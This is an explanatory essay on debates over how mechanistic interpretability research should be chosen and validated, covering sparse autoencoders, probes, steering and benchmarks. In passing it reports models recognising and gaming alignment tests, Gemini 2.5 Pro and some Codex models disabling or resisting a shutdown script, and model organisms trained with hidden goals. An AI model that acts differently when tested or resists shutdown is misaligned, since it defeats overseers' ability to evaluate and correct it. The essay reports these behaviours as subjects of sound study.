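# Defenses of curiosity-driven basic science against task-grounded interpretability

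## What mechanistic interpretability is and what is in dispute

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behavior from its internal workings. The field exists because developers do not write those workings by hand, but design a process to train the network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers. The trained network solves problems in ways that its developers did not choose and cannot simply read off from the numbers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the company does not understand how its models do most of what they do.

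Interpretability researchers disagree about how to choose projects and judge results. Critics of open-ended research want people who care about AI safety to work on problems where a practical test can show whether they have succeeded. Defenders answer that this would prevent the discoveries the field most needs.

### How one model closes a quotation mark

In the programming language Python, text can go between single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) worked out how one small language model picks the right closing mark.

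The model reads code as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words and punctuation) and holds a long list of numbers for each token. These numbers are the model's internal activity, and every layer of the network updates them. Fixed numbers called weights determine how one part of the activity affects another. The OpenAI researchers forced most of the weights to zero during training so that each neuron would have few connections to trace. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was not zero.

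Two of the numbers matter when the model processes an opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, while the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. They track two features, "this is a quotation mark" and "it is a double one". A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's reasoning, that the network represents internally.

An attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, does the rest. Each earlier token has a key, which governs how much weight the head gives it, and a value, which is what the head copies. Here the "quotation mark" feature supplies the key and the "single or double" feature supplies the value. At the end of the text, the head therefore picks out the opening mark and copies its type, and the model predicts the matching mark. Researchers call a set of connected components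 that together carry out one behavior a circuit. This one has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

A neat explanation can still be wrong, so Gao and colleagues tested theirs. When they froze everything outside their circuits at its average value, the model could still do the tasks. When they froze only the circuits, performance fell sharply. They also made a prediction from a second circuit, which tracks how deeply lists are nested. This circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a longer list should dilute the signal and mislead the model. Longer lists did mislead it, and they also misled ordinary models of similar ability. The prediction is arguably better evidence than the circuit diagram, because the researchers found the failure by reasoning from the mechanism.

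The example makes the field look somewhat more successful than it is. The team chose three circuits because they looked simple, interpreted them by hand, and spent about a day on each. It expects that sparse models like these will probably never match the most capable ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that a circuit explains only what some weights do for one task on one range of inputs, and that the same weight can take part in many other circuits.

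### The basic tools

Ordinary networks are harder to read because a single neuron often responds to things that seem to have nothing in common. The usual explanation, superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. Researchers address this problem with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes using many features at once, in the hope that each dictionary entry will stand for one recognizable thing.

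*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's essay from the autumn of 2026, questions whether researchers need this detour. It argues that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons in modern models have one main job. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center disagreed, responding that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review.

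A linear probe is a simpler tool, a basic classifier trained to detect some property from the model's internal activity. The researcher trains it on examples with and without the property, such as honest and dishonest answers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. For that reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, treats probes as useful clues but not as mechanistic explanations by themselves.

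Researchers can change a model's behavior with a steering vector, a direction that they add to or subtract from the model's internal activity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used one in testing its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misbehavior on Anthropic's alignment tests, largely because it recognized them as tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for that recognition, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

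Ablation, such as the freezing in the quotation-mark study, means removing or replacing part of a network's activity to see what depends on it. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* reports a related experiment that used substitution on a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers swapped in the features for California, it answered Sacramento. Researchers usually use tests like these to measure faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes.

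All of these methods are hard to check on a real model because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Researchers get around this problem with model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a known flaw, such as a hidden goal, so that colleagues who have not been told what it is can try to find it. However, an artificial flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Nanda and colleagues note that in one such exercise, the investigators had access to data that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some winning solutions were close to a clever text search.

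### What the two sides want

At the start of 2025, the field's aims were broad enough to include both camps. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, lists among those aims monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing a model's mechanisms, predicting what it will do in new situations and extracting knowledge that humans lack. It defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, "or to accomplish other practical goals". Much of the later dispute concerns the difference between the two parts of this definition. Predicting behavior on any input requires a nearly complete account of the network, while a practical goal may need only a small part of one.

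The review also separates two ways of working. In reverse engineering, researchers break a network into parts, propose what each part does, then test the proposals. In concept-based work, they start with an idea, such as deception, and look for whatever in the network corresponds to it. Sharkey and colleagues think reverse engineering is necessary because networks can solve problems in ways people would not guess. For example, one small model learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) with a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves. Researchers recognized this only in retrospect, and would probably not have included it in a list of concepts to look for.

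In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal, and urged others who share its concern with safety to do something similar. Nanda and colleagues call their new approach pragmatic interpretability. It is a form of task-grounded interpretability, in which researchers choose or judge their work by results on a task outside interpretability. The DeepMind team relies on proxy tasks, measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for goals for future models. Leo Gao, who led the quotation-mark study, published a defense of full understanding within the week.

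Neither side wants the other's work to stop. Nanda and colleagues call reverse engineering "one bet among several" and say it need not end. They accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and report that their own team disagrees about how many. They claim that the next safety-minded researcher or grant would do more good on work with a practical test. Defenders of curiosity-driven research dispute that claim.

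What the next researcher should work on depends partly on what current researchers are doing, and on this point the critics' case is less firm than their conclusion. The DeepMind team believes that most of the field favors curiosity-driven basic science, meaning research whose next step depends on what looks interesting or puzzling. Full reverse engineering, which its supporters call ambitious interpretability, is the narrower goal of understanding a network's computation completely or nearly so. The team says it finds it hard to tell whether too many people pursue that goal.

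### Three questions that run together

Much of the argument becomes clearer when one separates three decisions: how to choose a project, how to check that a finding is true, and how complete an understanding to aim for. A researcher can be strict about one of these and relaxed about another.

In a project that the DeepMind team supervised, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando used sparse autoencoders to study why models make up facts. They happened to find features that seemed to respond to people and things according to whether the model knew anything about them, though no task had directed them to look for such features. They tested the features strictly by using them to steer the model, which then invented answers where it would have admitted ignorance, or professed ignorance of simple facts it knew. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that many vectors could disrupt a model's habit of saying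 "I don't know", but they take this result seriously because the search that found the features made no reference to that habit.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic takes a similar approach. Its project on test recognition began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks valuable as a final check but not much help during the research.

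Conversely, a team can fix its task on the first day and still fool itself. DeepMind researchers give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception.

Explanations also differ in how complete they are. The quotation-mark study gives a nearly complete account of a tiny piece of behavior, on a task its researchers chose beforehand. Researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model, while understanding only a small part of it, and the steering still exposed a broken safety test. But such partial understanding makes the result less certain, because the steering vector might have carried concepts related to misbehavior and so caused some of the behavior it appeared to reveal. Nanda and colleagues doubt this,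 but they list it as a possibility to rule out.

### The four replies as checkable claims

Defenders of open-ended research make four main replies to the critics. Each implies something about how research turns out, so evidence from past research can support or weaken it.

| The reply | What would count for it | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A young field needs case studies before it can build good benchmarks. | Early benchmarks turn out to measure the wrong thing, and detailed case studies supply the ideas that fix them. | Tasks that researchers set up without such case studies lead to findings that hold on new models. |
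| Nobody can plan the most important findings in advance. | Open-ended projects yield more useful methods for the effort spent than projects with a stated purpose. | Projects with a stated purpose do as well or better, or open-ended work pays off only after someone gives it a task. |
| Task tests reward shallow methods, which score well without revealing how the model produces the behavior. | Methods that win on a task fail when conditions change, while methods based on the mechanism keep working. | The simple winners keep winning under new conditions, or better tasks expose the shortcuts. |
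| Only full reverse engineering can give strong guarantees about a model's behavior. | A nearly complete account of a network rules out failures that partial methods cannot. | Partial methods give equally strong assurance, or a nearly complete account still leaves failures open. |

Some of the replies could succeed even if others fail. The appeals to case studies and to unplanned discovery support a way of choosing projects, and they could be right even if nobody ever reverse engineers a large model. The argument from guarantees concerns completeness, and it could succeed even if every step toward a full account were carefully planned. The complaint about shallow methods concerns how results are checked, and a critic can accept it and respond by designing harder tasks.

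Evidence that benchmarks mislead or that methods break under new conditions will be easier to find, because published work tends to document these failures. The claim about unplanned findings is harder to test because it requires comparing success rates, and people remember open-ended projects that produced results far better than the many that did not.

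## The case for testing interpretability on tasks

The DeepMind team came to this position late. For nearly three years, other safety researchers had complained that interpretability researchers mostly compared their methods with one another's, using measures they had designed themselves, which left outsiders little way to tell a real advance from an appealing picture.

### Early critics

Stephen Casper made the complaint in a 2023 series of posts, the *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. Orgad, Barez and colleagues cite him in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) for the argument that weak evaluation slows progress toward practical tools.

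The same year, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. He thought that using it to catch a deceptive model was out of reach, and that too many junior researchers were choosing the field over more useful safety work. He has since softened some of these views. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) worked better than he had expected, and he later said that "out of reach" was a little too strong and that he had undervalued the indirect benefits of understanding how models work. But he stood by his central criticism, and still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical goal on anything but a toy problem.

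*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue from 2023, includes a milder sceptic, who calls the field a reasonable bet and accepts that new methods may need support for a while before they can compete. This participant doesn't think every project must start from a detailed plan for making AI safer, but wants each to have either some empirical grounding, most simply by getting better over time at a useful task, or a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful. That standard leaves room for full reverse engineering, whose supporters offer such an argument, but is harder to meet for a project justified only by someone's interest in it.

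The sceptic also distrusted the field's measure of success. Researchers can replace part of a model with their explanation of that part and see how much of the model's performance survives. But even a small, weak model gets most of the way to a strong model's score on this measure. The sceptic's rough estimate was that an explanation capturing less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would describe something no better than GPT-3.5. An explanation that captured 90% might therefore leave out everything that makes the stronger model dangerous. The other main participant found this compelling, but answered that the differences between the two models are probably large but concentrated in a few crucial places.

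### Marks's fair fight

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* names Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, among the people who influenced the DeepMind team. In an August 2024 talk, Marks described the fear that interpretability findings are illusions and the fear that they are true but do not matter.

His example of an illusion is the saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. In 2018, researchers applied a popular technique for making these maps to a network with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the maps looked just as convincing. The technique had apparently been picking out edges in the image, which requires no insight into the network. Researchers now run this check routinely, but they invented it after the illusion had spread, and the next kind of claim may need a check nobody has thought of yet.

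Marks's remedy is to use the finding for something. He wants more interpretability researchers to show that their methods beat other methods, in a fair comparison, on a downstream application, meaning a task whose goal makes no reference to interpretability. Making a model more honest qualifies, but finding the circuit for a behavior does not, because only an interpretability method could do it. The comparison is fair if every method gets the same resources. For example, if a new technique for honesty uses a set of honest and dishonest answers, the researcher should also try asking the model to be honest, showing it some of those answers in the prompt, and training it on them.

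Marks uses his own work to show how demanding this is. He and his colleagues built a method called SHIFT to keep a classifier from relying on gender when it identified people's professions from their biographies. In the training examples, profession and gender always went together. SHIFT found the parts of the model that seemed to track gender and switched them off, and it beat the only reasonable alternative the team could think of. Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies worked about as well. He now worries that SHIFT is an elaborate way to delete words, and will keep worrying until someone finds a task where SHIFT works and deletion fails.

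The biography problem is also artificial, since in practice one could collect better examples. Marks accepts this because he sees the task as a way to validate the insight, which a toy task can do. The weakness of his rule is that a win is only against the best rival found so far, so it is always provisional. A loss to a simple method is more informative, at least about that task.

### The DeepMind procedure

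Marks's rule is better at showing that a finding is true than that it is important. The DeepMind team gives this as a reason for adding another step. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a process in which researchers begin with an account of how their work could help advanced AI go well. They use this account to pick a "North Star", a problem whose solution would be real progress toward that goal. Because the North Star usually concerns future models, they then choose a proxy task they can attempt today.

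Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang followed these steps in order in a project that the team supervised. The broad aim was to improve fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a model's behavior. Training data sometimes contains a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove. For example, a capable model may notice hints that it is in training. The North Star was to control what a model learns when such a cue is present. For the proxy task, the researchers put a misleading cue in every training example and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. Several methods failed. The one that worked removed, during fine-tuning, the parts of the model's internal activity that corresponded to the unwanted concept.

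Researchers should judge a proxy task by asking whether success on it would convince them that they had made progress toward the North Star. If it would not, they need a different task. They should also keep looking for ways to do well on the task without making that progress, and replace the task when it stops tracking the goal.

The team also recommends what it calls method minimalism, which means starting with the method that takes the least work. It did this when investigating why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown. The model was solving a series of math problems when it received notice that it would be shut down before it could finish, and in some runs it disabled the shutdown script. The researchers began by reading the model's written reasoning, which took much less work than examining its internal activity would have. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused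 about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not investigate further. This explanation may not cover every model, since the safety group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

The procedure also has a version for researchers who want to follow their curiosity. They should start with a topic that is likely to matter, such as the behavior of current reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Toy models and very small language models are excluded by default because their quirks may not carry over to the systems people worry about. The quotation-mark study, which used a tiny purpose-built network, would therefore need special justification. Researchers then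 explore freely for a fixed period, reviewing what they have found every few days. The DeepMind team sets itself an ambitious limit of two weeks. At the end, researchers look for a task that could confirm their findings. If they cannot find one, they may extend the period once before moving on.

Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin worked roughly this way when they compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two models' predictions differed mainly at a few points, such as the start of sentences beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to check its work. Given the "Wait", the base model could continue quite well. This suggested that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right points. To test the idea, the researchers generated text with the base model and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination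 recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They had thought of the task only after the discovery, which the procedure allows.

The final test should not depend on interpretability's own concepts. Suppose a researcher thinks an SAE feature represents a model's awareness of being tested. Showing that the feature affects the model and that the examples that activate it most look right is weak evidence, since both observations assume the researcher has read the feature correctly. Showing that a vector made from prompts about testing changes how often the model resorts to blackmail is better evidence. The team does not require every such test to be useful in itself. When the aim is understanding, a prediction that could have failed is enough, provided the thing is worth understanding.

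This procedure is more permissive than its reputation suggests, and the team concedes a good deal to basic science. It says that the most important insights might come from undirected work and that short time limits might sacrifice some of them. It would let people working on new model architectures explore for longer, and it welcomes complicated methods, including those from full reverse engineering, if they demonstrably work. It also thinks Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic has good reason to relax the limits, given that team's research taste and early access to new models, but it does not accept that most researchers are in that position. It believes that they tend to persist too long with unproductive ideas and that, because researchers enjoy curiosity-driven work, the field does more of it than its value justifies.

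That last belief is a judgment about tastes and incentives, and the whole argument depends on it. The argument also depends on timing. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and takes seriously the chance that transformative AI arrives in two to five. A reader who is confident that there is much more time has less reason to hurry a young science, although the team would still want frequent tests because it thinks they speed up research.

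### The results that moved them

The DeepMind researchers had learned this partly from their own experience. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and made the autoencoders' reconstructions more accurate. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody knew how much a somewhat smaller error mattered.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, reported testing the technique on the task of detecting whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose. Their detectors used the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. They trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts, some of which used jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards), then tested them on about 3,850 prompts from other sources with different jailbreaks. The test set also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat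 a dangerous question in capital letters.

An ordinary linear probe worked better on the new prompts than detectors built from a few SAE features. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a detector limited to a few recognizable concepts should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. The probe scored above 0.999 on the new prompts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best single SAE feature could not even fit the training examples. Detectors with about twenty features could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

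Part of the problem was that the autoencoders lost information the task needed. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activity scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activity.

The linear probe was already nearly perfect, so the task could show that SAEs were unnecessary but could hardly have shown that they were better. The researchers had also used SAEs to clean the data, which helped the linear probe. After seeing the results, they were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should have outperformed the probe, since "harmful purpose" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model.

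In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the technique much more broadly, on 113 classification problems, including whether a headline had run on the front page and whether one sentence follows from another. They asked whether a practitioner who picks whichever of five standard kinds of classifier does best on held-back data would do better with SAE probes as a further option. Under normal conditions, the practitioner would choose SAE probes for 14 of the 113 problems, and average performance would be slightly lower than without them.

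The researchers had expected SAEs to help when data was poor, so they cut the training set to as few as two examples and, in a separate test, made one class up to nineteen times as common as the other. Having SAE probes as an extra option brought no meaningful improvement in either case. They also compared an SAE probe with a standard one after mislabeling up to half of the examples, and again after changing the test material, for instance by translating it or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The standard probe performed better on average.

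*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the researchers had wanted SAEs to win. Several times they saw promising early results, looked harder for a strong rival method, and found that the advantage disappeared. This is perhaps the best argument for Marks's rule, because the researchers reached this result while hoping for the opposite.

Steering produced the most lopsided numbers. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested methods on lists of 500 concepts at two layers in each of two Gemma models. One task was to detect a concept in a text. The other was to make the model work the concept into its answers. For steering, another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently, and the researchers combined the points in a way that heavily penalizes failure on any of the three. These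 are the average scores for some of the methods:

| Method | Detection (1 is perfect) | Steering (2 is perfect) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method that learns to detect and steer together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
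| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Counting words was far better at detection than an SAE feature chosen by its published label. When Wu and colleagues used labeled examples to choose the feature instead, the SAE matched word counting at detection but steered no better than before. They attribute the SAE's poor performance partly to the published labels. An automatic system wrote these labels, and it tended to describe features in terms of individual words and miss more abstract ideas.

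The table also poses a problem for the critics. Steering with a difference of averages scored barely a quarter as much as prompting, yet the DeepMind team's main example, the finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized tests, relied on a similarly simple steering vector. It is easy to prompt a model to mention baseball, but much harder to prompt it to forget that it may be in a test. A method can therefore do badly on one task and be the best available for another, so a ranking of methods depends as much on the choice of task as on the methods.

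Smith and colleagues found their own results disheartening but not decisive. They gave more weight to the fact that so many groups had looked for a clear win and found only a few narrow successes, such as stopping a model from writing one type of code pattern. If SAEs were a great advance, they reasoned, convincing uses should not be so hard to find. They gave basic SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the whole field had invested too much in it.

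### How the verdict held up in 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly reversed the result on steering in *Steering LLMs?*. They suspected that the SAE features' labels were the problem and replaced them. They took posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched each feature to the tag whose posts most reliably activated it. They kept up to 50 of the best matches for each forum and adjusted the steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the features then steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though prompting still did better.

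This supports the features more than it supports the technique. Jørgensen and Hansen chose concepts for which good features existed, whereas someone with a practical problem can't choose the concept. Their tags may also have been easier targets, since prompting improved with them too. They doubt that steering of this kind is useful in a finished product and describe it as controlled damage to the model. They see it as useful for checking that a feature matches its label.

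The negative result for detection still holds. *Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) introduces a new design that beats its competitors on a popular set of five probing problems, but beats them only marginally on the 113 problems from 2025.

That larger set of 113 problems also held up when Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six measures in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. He reran the measures with different random seeds, tracked their scores during training, and where possible checked them against artificial data whose true features he knew. The 113 problems gave the most reliable measure. Its scores varied by about 0.2% between runs, although even it did not separate similar designs well. Two other measures failed badly. In some settings their scores fell during training, as if training made the autoencoders worse. One of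 the two was an adaptation of SHIFT, the method that Marks had used to illustrate a fair fight. Defenders of case studies could fairly cite this as evidence that a good demonstration does not automatically make a good benchmark.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) reports a problem similar to the one with saliency maps. The researchers trained SAEs with an essential part either frozen at random values or held close to them. If the usual measures detect real learning, these restricted SAEs should have done much worse than normally trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on an automated test of how well a language model could interpret their features, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's knowledge. The researchers also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common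 than others. Three of the four SAE designs tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

Critics can take this as proof that the field's internal measures were never enough. But probing, the kind of test they recommend, barely distinguished the crippled autoencoders from the real ones. Only the comparison with a strong outside method showed that neither helped much.

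### What sparse autoencoders are still good for

In all these failures, the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that this explains the failures. If someone can name a concept, they can usually collect examples of it and train a probe. An SAE doesn't need those examples, so it can reveal concepts that nobody thought to name, such as an unsuspected bias in a model's decisions or a factor that predicts patients' health.

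The DeepMind team reached a similar view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which calls SAEs a powerful tool for finding unexpected things. It lists among their successes the features for known and unknown entities and the recovery of a hidden goal from a model organism. SAEs also exposed a flaw in the data for the harmful-prompt study. Early on, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by relying on punctuation. The team fixed the data and doubts that it would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone.

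Even for discovery, the advantage of SAEs is uncertain. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find similar flaws in datasets, then found that simpler methods could reveal them too, such as running a linear probe over a large body of ordinary text and reading the passages that activate it most. Discovery is also harder to score than detection, because no one can list in advance what a method should find. The claim that SAEs are good at discovery rests on a handful of striking examples, with far fewer head-to-head comparisons than the claim that they are bad at probing.

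### Judging research by what people do with it

By 2026 the argument had spread well beyond AI safety. Orgad and colleagues, who come mostly from universities, want the whole field of interpretability to adopt actionability as a standard. They call work actionable if its insights guide actions toward some goal outside interpretability. An action is a decision that a person would not otherwise have made, such as a developer's choice to remove some training data, a doctor's choice to overrule a model's diagnosis, or a regulator's demand for a change.

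Orgad and colleagues grade research on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action to take. "This could inform safety research" ranks near the bottom, and full instructions rank near the top. Validation is how well anyone has shown that the action works. Early studies of circuits score low on both scales, while methods for editing a specific fact in a model, which built on research into where models store facts, score high on both. Like Marks, they want interpretability methods compared with prompting and fine-tuning, and they object to "grading on a curve" by comparing these methods only with each other. They report that reviewers at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability marked more than a fifth of the submissions as not actionable enough.

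This criterion serves a different purpose from a proxy task. A researcher uses a proxy task to decide whether to continue, and the DeepMind team does not much care whether anyone needs the task done today. Orgad and colleagues want results to be of practical use, which need not concern safety. A tool that helps radiologists decide when to trust a model would meet their standard, but it would satisfy the DeepMind team only if it also brought some North Star closer. A successful prediction about how a model will behave can satisfy the DeepMind team, but by itself it would not count as an action under Orgad and colleagues' criterion, because nobody has yet decided anything differently as a result.

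Actionability is also less helpful for choosing a project. Orgad and colleagues call exploratory work imperative and say they do not disagree with David Bau, a researcher who defends curiosity because nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. One of their examples fits his argument fairly well. Researchers studying small language models found induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern by looking back to its earlier occurrence. According to Orgad and colleagues, that finding later influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the standard architecture for language models.

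## Whether a young field needs case studies before benchmarks

Setting a task for interpretability requires deciding what to measure, and some defenders of open-ended research think too little is known to decide well. Olah and Jermyn argue for this view in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (March 2024), drawing on their experience at Anthropic. They want interpretability researchers to rely much more on qualitative work, looking closely at individual examples instead of condensing them into a score.

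Olah and Jermyn argue that observation should come before measurement in a young field, though they have nothing against numbers in general. Biologists discovered cells by looking at them, and counting white blood cells became a useful tool only decades later. Chemists saw spectral lines, the separate bands of color in the light from a heated substance, long before the physicist Niels Bohr used them to work out how electrons behave. Most researchers today trained in mature fields that already had standard measurements. Olah and Jermyn worry that these researchers bring the habits of those fields to interpretability, where people still disagree about whether "feature" is the right concept.

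### From misleading numbers to close inspection

The argument starts from the claim that a number is informative only if it tracks the property people care about. Olah and Jermyn illustrate this with Anscombe's quartet, four small sets of points that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. All four sets have the same spread, a horizontal average of 9, a vertical average of about 7.5, and a correlation of about 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. On a graph, the sets look nothing alike. The first is a loose upward-sloping cloud, the second is a smooth arch, and the third is a straight line with one stray point. In the fourth, ten points stand in a vertical column, and one point far to the right produces the whole correlation.

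People in a mature field know what their usual statistics leave out. In interpretability, Olah and Jermyn often see papers that define a metric, assert that it corresponds to some interesting property, and then measure it carefully, with repeated runs and error bars. Careful measurement doesn't show that the metric tracks the property. Olah and Jermyn call this a kind of cargo-cult science, the physicist Richard Feynman's term for work that has the form of science but lacks the substance.

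Their next premise is that a young field doesn't know which hypotheses to compare. Physicists have already narrowed the options enough to design a gravitational-wave experiment that tests general relativity against one particular rival, and a single measurement may settle the matter. A physicist in the 1800s who wondered what powers the Sun would not have considered nuclear physics, so no test between the options they did consider could have given the right answer. Olah and Jermyn conclude that researchers should first study examples in enough detail to suggest new hypotheses. They say metrics should come from that study, and that people should distrust them at first.

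They also offer two reasons why researchers use numbers too soon. The first is that a line graph needs only one number per point and anyone can read it, whereas showing thousands of features in detail requires custom software, much as early chemists had to make their own glassware. The second is that numbers are easier to defend, because a researcher who presents results in a familiar format is at least recognizably doing science.

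The premises are stronger than the conclusion. If metrics can mislead, researchers should look closely first only if looking misleads them less, and that needs its own evidence. The second premise is also mainly about the inside of the network. People can know that they want a model to stop lying without a theory of features, just as doctors could count deaths long before they understood infection. Olah and Jermyn's warning applies most directly to the measures that interpretability researchers invented for themselves, which the critics also distrust.

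Defenders can still argue that the first premise applies to practical tasks. A task may have a clear goal but a poor test, as with the lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. Someone had to think about how models deceive before they could see the flaw in a benchmark full of such admissions.

### A penalty that improved the scores

Olah and Jermyn give an example from their own team. Sparse autoencoders are trained with a penalty that keeps most features inactive, and this penalty normally grows in proportion to how strongly each feature is active. It also makes the active features weaker than they should be, an effect called shrinkage. The team suspected that shrinkage was partly why its autoencoders preserved less of the model's performance than hoped.

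The February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes the attempted remedy, which replaced the penalty with one based on tanh, a function that rises and then levels off. The new penalty still pushes barely active features toward zero but gives strongly active ones almost no further push. The new autoencoders did better on the two standard metrics, often by a wide margin, preserving more of the model's performance for the same number of active features.

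Then the researchers looked at the features and found them much harder to interpret. The new autoencoders had many more features that were active very often, some more than 10% of the time, and a feature that common can hardly stand for anything specific. The team varied the penalty and the autoencoder's design but couldn't fix the problem, and put the idea aside.

This is good evidence for the first premise, since both metrics improved while what they were meant to measure got worse. It is weaker evidence for a general preference for inspection over measurement, because the team found the problem by inspection but traced its cause using another metric, how often each feature fires.

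Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2025) recommended a training recipe that again used a tanh penalty, along with a learned threshold below which each feature stays inactive and a small extra penalty to stop features from dying out. The team had not tested every choice separately, so it is hard to say which change made the tanh penalty usable. The close look in 2024 had correctly rejected a particular set of autoencoders, but it could not show that the penalty itself was a mistake.

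Meanwhile the same team was turning its inspections into measurements, much as Olah and Jermyn recommend. The August 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) introduced evaluations of how interpretable an autoencoder's features are. But another note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread advises researchers to keep inspecting features by hand, because the training loss is an imperfect guide to how useful the features are.

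### The signal of structure

Olah and Jermyn admit that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative research. Their main safeguard is what they call the signal of structure, a pattern that could not have come from the measuring method or any other outside source. Such a pattern must reflect something in the object itself, even if nobody yet understands what.

Olah and Jermyn use Robert Hooke, who saw cells through a microscope in the 17th century, as their model. A lens can produce flare and distortion, but not rows of detailed little compartments. It also doesn't matter how many dull specimens Hooke examined first. In ordinary statistics, reporting only the best of hundreds of attempts would make a result worthless, because one of them would probably look good by chance. Olah and Jermyn think some patterns are too detailed for chance to produce in any realistic number of attempts.

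Olah and Jermyn see the same thing in InceptionV1, an image classification network. Some of its neurons are curve detectors, which respond to curved edges, and the weights connecting these neurons form an intricate pattern. They say people can argue about what the pattern means, but it is too complex to be noise.

Olah and Jermyn make an exception for saliency maps, which can look richly structured even though much of the structure comes from the original image. Whenever a network processes an input, a pattern in the result may come from the input or the network, so researchers have to consider every source before attributing it to the network. In such cases, Olah and Jermyn want some other argument or experiment.

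The exception covers much of interpretability. To learn what a feature or neuron represents, researchers usually collect the passages of text that activate it most and look for a common theme. Those passages depend on the text as well as the network. The weights between curve detectors are better evidence because they contain no image.

### Two persuasive patterns

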